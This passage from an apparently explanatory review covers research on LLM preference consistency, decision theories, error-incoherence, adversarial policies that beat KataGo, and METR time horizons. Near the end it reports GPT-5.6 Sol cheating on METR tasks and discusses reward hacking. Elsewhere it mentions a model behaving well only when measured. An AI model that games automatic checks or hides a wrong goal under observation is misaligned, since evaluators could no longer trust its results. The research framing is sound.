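| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
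| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
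| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The low reflexivity scores are less alarming than they look, because a model loses nothing by always picking the same letter when both investments are identical. Position mattered less as the choice became more important. Among the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one investment was plainly better. It decided 14 per cent of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and 42 per cent of those in which the two investments had equal estimated utility.

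The Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o families each include a smaller and a larger model. In all three, the larger model was at least as transitive as the smaller one but scored lower on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which measures whether a model's preference between two options stays the same when the other options change. But a model with firm preferences can get a low score on this measure. If its odds of choosing one option over another rise from 1,000 to 1 to 5,000 to 1, it scores only 0.33, although it will make the same choice almost every time. The larger Llama and Qwen models had firmer preferences than the smaller ones, which may explain their lower scores. GPT-4o did not have firmer preferences than GPT-4o mini, so this can't be the whole explanation.

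A model can also be consistent under each of two wordings and still contradict itself between them. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion, β, by assuming that it valued investments as follows, with both figures in percentage points:

value = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

Suppose one investment returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. A model prefers the safer one if its β is above about 0.0056. The smaller Llama model had a β of 0.0091 with the original wording and 0.00015 when the same facts appeared in a compact layout, so it would lean towards the safer investment in one case and the riskier one in the other. Yet its transitivity score was at least 0.99 both times. Someone who controlled the wording could charge it for a swap in one layout and for the reverse swap in the other.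 (Both of its preferences were weak, so it would often refuse.)

The larger Llama model's β varied only from 0.0032 to 0.0050 across three wordings, and Gemma 4's barely changed. This suggests that larger models have steadier preferences, but in the Qwen family the smaller model was steadier.

The models gave all these answers without reasoning first, whereas today's leading models usually reason at length before they answer. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the bias towards one position grew stronger in all four. Their experiment doesn't show whether this also happens in larger models trained to reason.

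Training can remove some of these faults. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of the smaller Llama model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and to ignore both the order of the options and any third option that was worse than the other two. Both copies reached their targets almost exactly on new questions, and their reflexivity scores rose to about 0.99. On irrelevant alternatives, the less risk-averse copy improved from 0.92 to 0.95, but the other fell to 0.80, although its training had targeted that fault too. The more risk-averse copy also became slightly less transitive. So optimisation pressure against several inconsistencies at once may not reduce all of them.

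### Preferences that don't produce effort

Someone who wants an outcome should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. On held-out pairs, the utilities predicted the models' choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 across models and domains.

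They then gave each model four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

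Across 8,400 pairs, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the contests that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

A rational agent might also show no difference if it didn't mind effort. Suppose it values one prize at 10 and another at 2, and trying harder raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Extra effort is then worth 1 for the better prize and 0.2 for the worse one. If the agent values avoiding the extra effort at 0.5, it will try harder only for the better prize. If it doesn't mind the effort, it will do its best for both, and the judges will see no difference.

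But these models were not doing their best. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to perform well, the resulting essays won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Offering a model a prize it ranked highly brought no such improvement, even compared with a prompt that offered no prize. Widening the gap in utility between the two prizes did not help either, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote.

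Other cues did affect quality. Entries written when the prompt called the models "world-class" beat those written when it called them "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse, and their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated prize. So the models didn't ignore the prize. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality need not mean that the models were weighing up outcomes.

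Training may also explain why the plea worked and the prizes didn't. A plea for excellence indicates what kind of text to produce, and the models responded with longer entries and rarer words. The nationality of the people a sponsor will save gives no such guidance, and developers have little reason to reward a model for writing better when a prize matches its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences are not desires that motivate behaviour. They did not test the latest frontier models, whose results could differ.

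We can't call the models irrational on this evidence. If the fitted utilities represent the models' final goals, the models passed up an easy chance to promote those goals, which is a failure of instrumental rationality. If the utilities only summarise how the models answer comparison questions, the models had no goal to fail at. Consistent answers fit both interpretations, so we can't infer from a high consistency score how effectively a model will pursue anything. Nor does a low score show that a model will be ineffective, since one with inconsistent preferences about kayaks and horses might still carry out a user's instructions very well.

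Elicited preferences predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Refusals, donation advice and answers to open questions all involve a choice or a recommendation, so they are closer to the questions used to elicit the preferences than a task such as writing a good essay is.

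Models' answers don't perfectly match even their choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict what they would do in the final round of several games. There were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning could not explain a mismatch. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the models obtained for themselves. The effects on partners and on the environment varied with the game and the model.

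### Newcomb-like problems

A model with perfectly consistent preferences still needs a way to choose when somebody has predicted its choice. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some of the questions test capability and have answers that decision theorists agree on, while others test attitudes, on which decision theorists differ. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. Each model's attitudes were also fairly consistent across types of question.

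An attitude question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) asks whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. A capability question asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she faces a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The mask could help if she would take one box without seeing the money but both after seeing it, because the predictor would foresee that seeing the money would change her choice. A model can answer a capability question like this correctly by working out what each decision theory recommends, even if it follows none of them when it acts.

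In 2026, researchers asked two more recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory was correct. Each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100, although philosophers still disagree on the question. The models may have learned this view from similar writings, so their agreement is weak evidence that the theory is right.

Further training can also change a model's decision theory without giving it any new argument. In the same experiments, the researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, neither got any. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers collected 16 answers to each problem and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15.

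Suppose Kimi cooperated in 12 of its 16 answers and defected in 4. Each cooperating answer would average (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47 points, and each defecting answer 24/15, or 1.6 points. The training strengthens answers that score above the group's average, so defection becomes more common, even though every answer scores zero once all 16 defect. After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On Oesterheld's attitude questions, about a third of its purely evidential answers switched to purely causal ones. If the researchers had rewarded each group for its total score, the training would have favoured cooperation, because every additional cooperating answer raises the total.

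## Errors and exploitable weaknesses of highly capable AI systems

A model that ranks options consistently may still make erratic mistakes when it writes a program or plays a game. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents behave more erratically as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory. Yudkowsky had predicted the opposite, that agents will look more coherent as they become more capable.

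### A survey of impressions

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the theory with a survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Four people listed 60 entities in all, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, answering variously worded questions about how well a single fixed goal explained each entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. The raters didn't know the hypothesis. Among creatures, AI models and institutions alike, the entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

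The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. A thermostat is easy to describe as having one goal because it does only one thing, but a large company does thousands of things, and an outsider may mistake its complicated purpose for a confused one. The choice of institutions could also have created the pattern. If an institution becomes well known by being either clever or single-minded, the two qualities will look opposed among famous institutions, just as intelligence and charm did among people who were already powerful.

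Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that, even if the raters were right, a less coherent agent might be more effective. Suppose effectiveness is an agent's total ability multiplied by the share of it that works towards the same end. A coherent agent with 20 units of ability and a share of 90 per cent would score 18, while a less coherent one with 100 units and a share of 50 per cent would score 50.

### Splitting an error in two

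Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. A language model generates text partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error, with each summed over all the questions.

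Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose two models estimate the length of a table in metres. The first model's estimates are 0.4 metres too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Its squared bias is 0.16 and its variance is 0.04, so its error is 0.20 and its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.2. The second model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03, so its error is only 0.05 but its error-incoherence is 0.6. A model's bias and variance can therefore both fall while its error-incoherence rises.

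Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025. The models answered exam questions from MMLU and the harder science test GPQA, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, a test that runs a series of checks on each repair. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For the exams, they put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each set, so some of the variance came from the examples.

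### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer in every group of tasks, and in software repair it rose with the number of actions they took. Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers to one question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern when they split SWE-bench attempts by number of actions.

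This control holds the question fixed but doesn't show that longer reasoning causes erratic errors. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it. The pattern would then come from the questions. Alternatively, a model may reason at greater length when it is already unsure. When the researchers used settings that allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which counts against length itself making errors more erratic.

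The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence was lower than that of smaller models on easy MMLU questions and higher on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

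Random errors are also easier to fix than systematic ones if a model can try again. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If the second model in the table example averaged ten estimates, its variance would fall from 0.03 to 0.003 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.13. But averaging can't correct an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

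### A toy optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model first learns the right target or first learns to pursue a target reliably. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on 20,000 example paths to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, computing every step from the position it had just reached.

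Bias here measures how far the average endpoint was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measures how widely the endpoints scattered. Both fell as networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it through many steps.

That describes these networks well, but it is weak evidence about agents with goals of their own. Every example path led to the right place, so the training gave the networks no other target to learn. When a small network missed the bottom, it was because it couldn't follow the path. The scatter also differs from that in the exams, which came from repeated attempts at one problem. These networks always chose the most likely next digit, so their scatter came from different starting points.

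### What the figure leaves out

Critics objected that error-incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A broken program that answers "B" to every question scores 0, the score for perfect coherence. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves on purpose, because a predictable player loses, and a measure that treats variation as a fault would give it a worse score.

The researchers accepted part of this. They adopted the narrower name "error-incoherence" and clarified that the figure covers only how a model's errors vary, not how many it makes. One of them also defended its relevance to safety, arguing that a model secretly pursuing the wrong goal would fail in the same direction each time, so its errors would show up as bias. This is true if the model pursues that goal during the test, but if it behaves well whenever someone is measuring it, the test will record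 only its unintended errors.

A more technical objection comes from Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. When a model answers an exam question with a single letter, the formula's "average answer" is almost entirely the letter it picks most often. If that letter is right, the bias vanishes and every slip counts as variance. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented answers to a question with three options. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. For a whole exam, the figure is roughly

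error-incoherence ≈ (answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (wrong answers).

Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small one gets four questions wrong every time and slips twice on each of the other six. Slips make up 12 of its 52 wrong answers, so its error-incoherence is 0.23. The large one gets one question wrong every time and slips once on each of the other nine. Slips make up 9 of its 19 wrong answers, so its error-incoherence is 0.47. The large model slips less often, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high because it makes fewer consistent mistakes.

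Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. The largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. This leaves little support for the idea that larger language models are less consistent on hard questions. The objection applies less to the trend with reasoning length, because the flaw in the formula inflates the figure when accuracy rises, and models were less accurate on the questions they thought about longest.

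Graham and colleagues also ran a test of their own, using 175 questions with a clear meaning and a serious or obvious answer. In one, a person who has had four beers asks whether it is fine to drive home. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among them Claude Fable 5, answered each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The spread of positions is

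H = −Σ p × ln(p), summed over every position,

where p is the share of answers that take a position. The number e^H then gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions. The sixteen models averaged 1.06. The test catches only glaring contradictions, so they may have subtler ones, but they seldom contradicted themselves on questions that mattered.

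Further training could undo this. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. It also became worse at arithmetic, so general damage might explain its inconsistency. But several other narrowly trained copies contradicted themselves more than the original did while doing just as well at arithmetic. Optimisation pressure can therefore add inconsistencies as well as remove them, without an obvious loss of skill.

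### Losing to a bad Go player

In all these tests, the questions stayed the same however the model behaved, but an opponent can look for the questions that a particular system gets wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent purely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

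The opponent doesn't play Go well. In its best-known attack, it lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs, although the opponent had never trained against them. People can learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

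Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: practice on positions built to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same attack.

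Average strength and worst-case soundness are different quantities:

average strength = Σ (share of games against an opponent) × (win rate against it), summed over all opponents

worst-case strength = the lowest win rate against any opponent

A program might win 99 per cent of its games against ordinary players but only 3 per cent against players who know a trick for beating it. If one player in 10,000 knows the trick, the program wins 98.99 per cent of its games, and its record gives almost no sign of a problem. If half of them learn it, the program wins only 51 per cent. Its skill hasn't changed, but its win rate depends on how many of its opponents know the trick.

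In game theory, an agent's "exploitability" is its worst-case loss compared with perfect play. A successful attack establishes a lower bound on a program's exploitability, but a failed attack shows much less because a better attacker might still win.

KataGo is a difficult case for Yudkowsky's rule that we shouldn't expect a much more capable agent to make a specific mistake we can already see, because an amateur can predict which mistake KataGo will make. Yudkowsky could reply that his argument concerns agents with general abilities, which would notice that they kept losing and change their play or refuse the game, whereas KataGo can do neither. Even so, KataGo's training strongly selected for good play, and people who knew exactly what was wrong failed to fix it. The case also weakens one defence of agents with flawed preferences, that a money pump needs an operator who understands them,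 because Wang and colleagues' opponent found KataGo's weakness by playing a copy of it again and again.

### Checking a better player's work

Even when people can't judge an AI system's answers directly, they can sometimes tell that it has made a mistake because its answers contradict one another. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested AI systems this way on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. If neither side can castle, a chess position and its left-to-right mirror image have the same value, so an engine should rate them equally. A superhuman engine they tested sometimes gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get better and then worse, which is impossible.

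Paleka and other researchers later scored AI forecasters by how much a trader could gain from their contradictions, as in a Dutch book. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, but the chess engine shows that great skill doesn't guarantee consistency. Passing consistency checks proves little by itself, because a forecaster that answered 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would satisfy many of them.

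### Tasks that take a week

AI agents can now complete long pieces of work, which might seem to require great consistency. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a human expert takes. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In 2025 GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

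Suppose, roughly, that each hour's worth of human work carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the task. An agent that succeeds half the time at GPT-5's horizon then has a risk of about 26 per cent an hour, while one that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks has a risk of only about 1.7 per cent. The second agent may correct more of its mistakes rather than make fewer. Either way, it has to keep its work directed at the same goal for much longer, which supports the earlier argument that long tasks require the whole process to be coherent.

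The assumption of a constant risk is too simple, though. It predicts that GPT-5 should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of up to 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Some tasks are evidently much harder than others of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

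These thirds allow a rough estimate of GPT-5's error-incoherence. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where it varied, then each of those tasks has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Each task it always failed has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. Most of the failures were consistent, but probably because GPT-5 couldn't do those tasks, not because it was pursuing some other goal. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the sign of a system that steadily pursues the wrong objective, but inability also produces bias.

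Success on long tasks and error-incoherence can also rise together. If an agent passed every task 99 per cent of the time, its squared bias on each would be 0.0001 and its variance 0.0099, so it would be extremely reliable and still have an error-incoherence of 0.99. Both can rise because the time horizon measures how much work an agent finishes, and error-incoherence describes only the kind of failures that remain.

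The time horizons themselves are less exact than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

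METR's tasks are mostly software problems that can be checked automatically, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon and still have a weakness like KataGo's. Its judgement may also lag behind its performance on these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the more open-ended tests in the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

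Another problem is that an agent may learn to pass an automatic check without doing the work. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

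Cheating of this kind is systematic rather than random. An agent that regularly finds ways round a check is skilfully pursuing the wrong target, like the machine whose only goal was a high reading from its smile detector. Hägele and colleagues thought their own tasks had no serious fault of this sort. But they warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to account for most of the remaining error as greater capability removes other errors. The most capable agents would then fail less often, but their failures would be more systematic.
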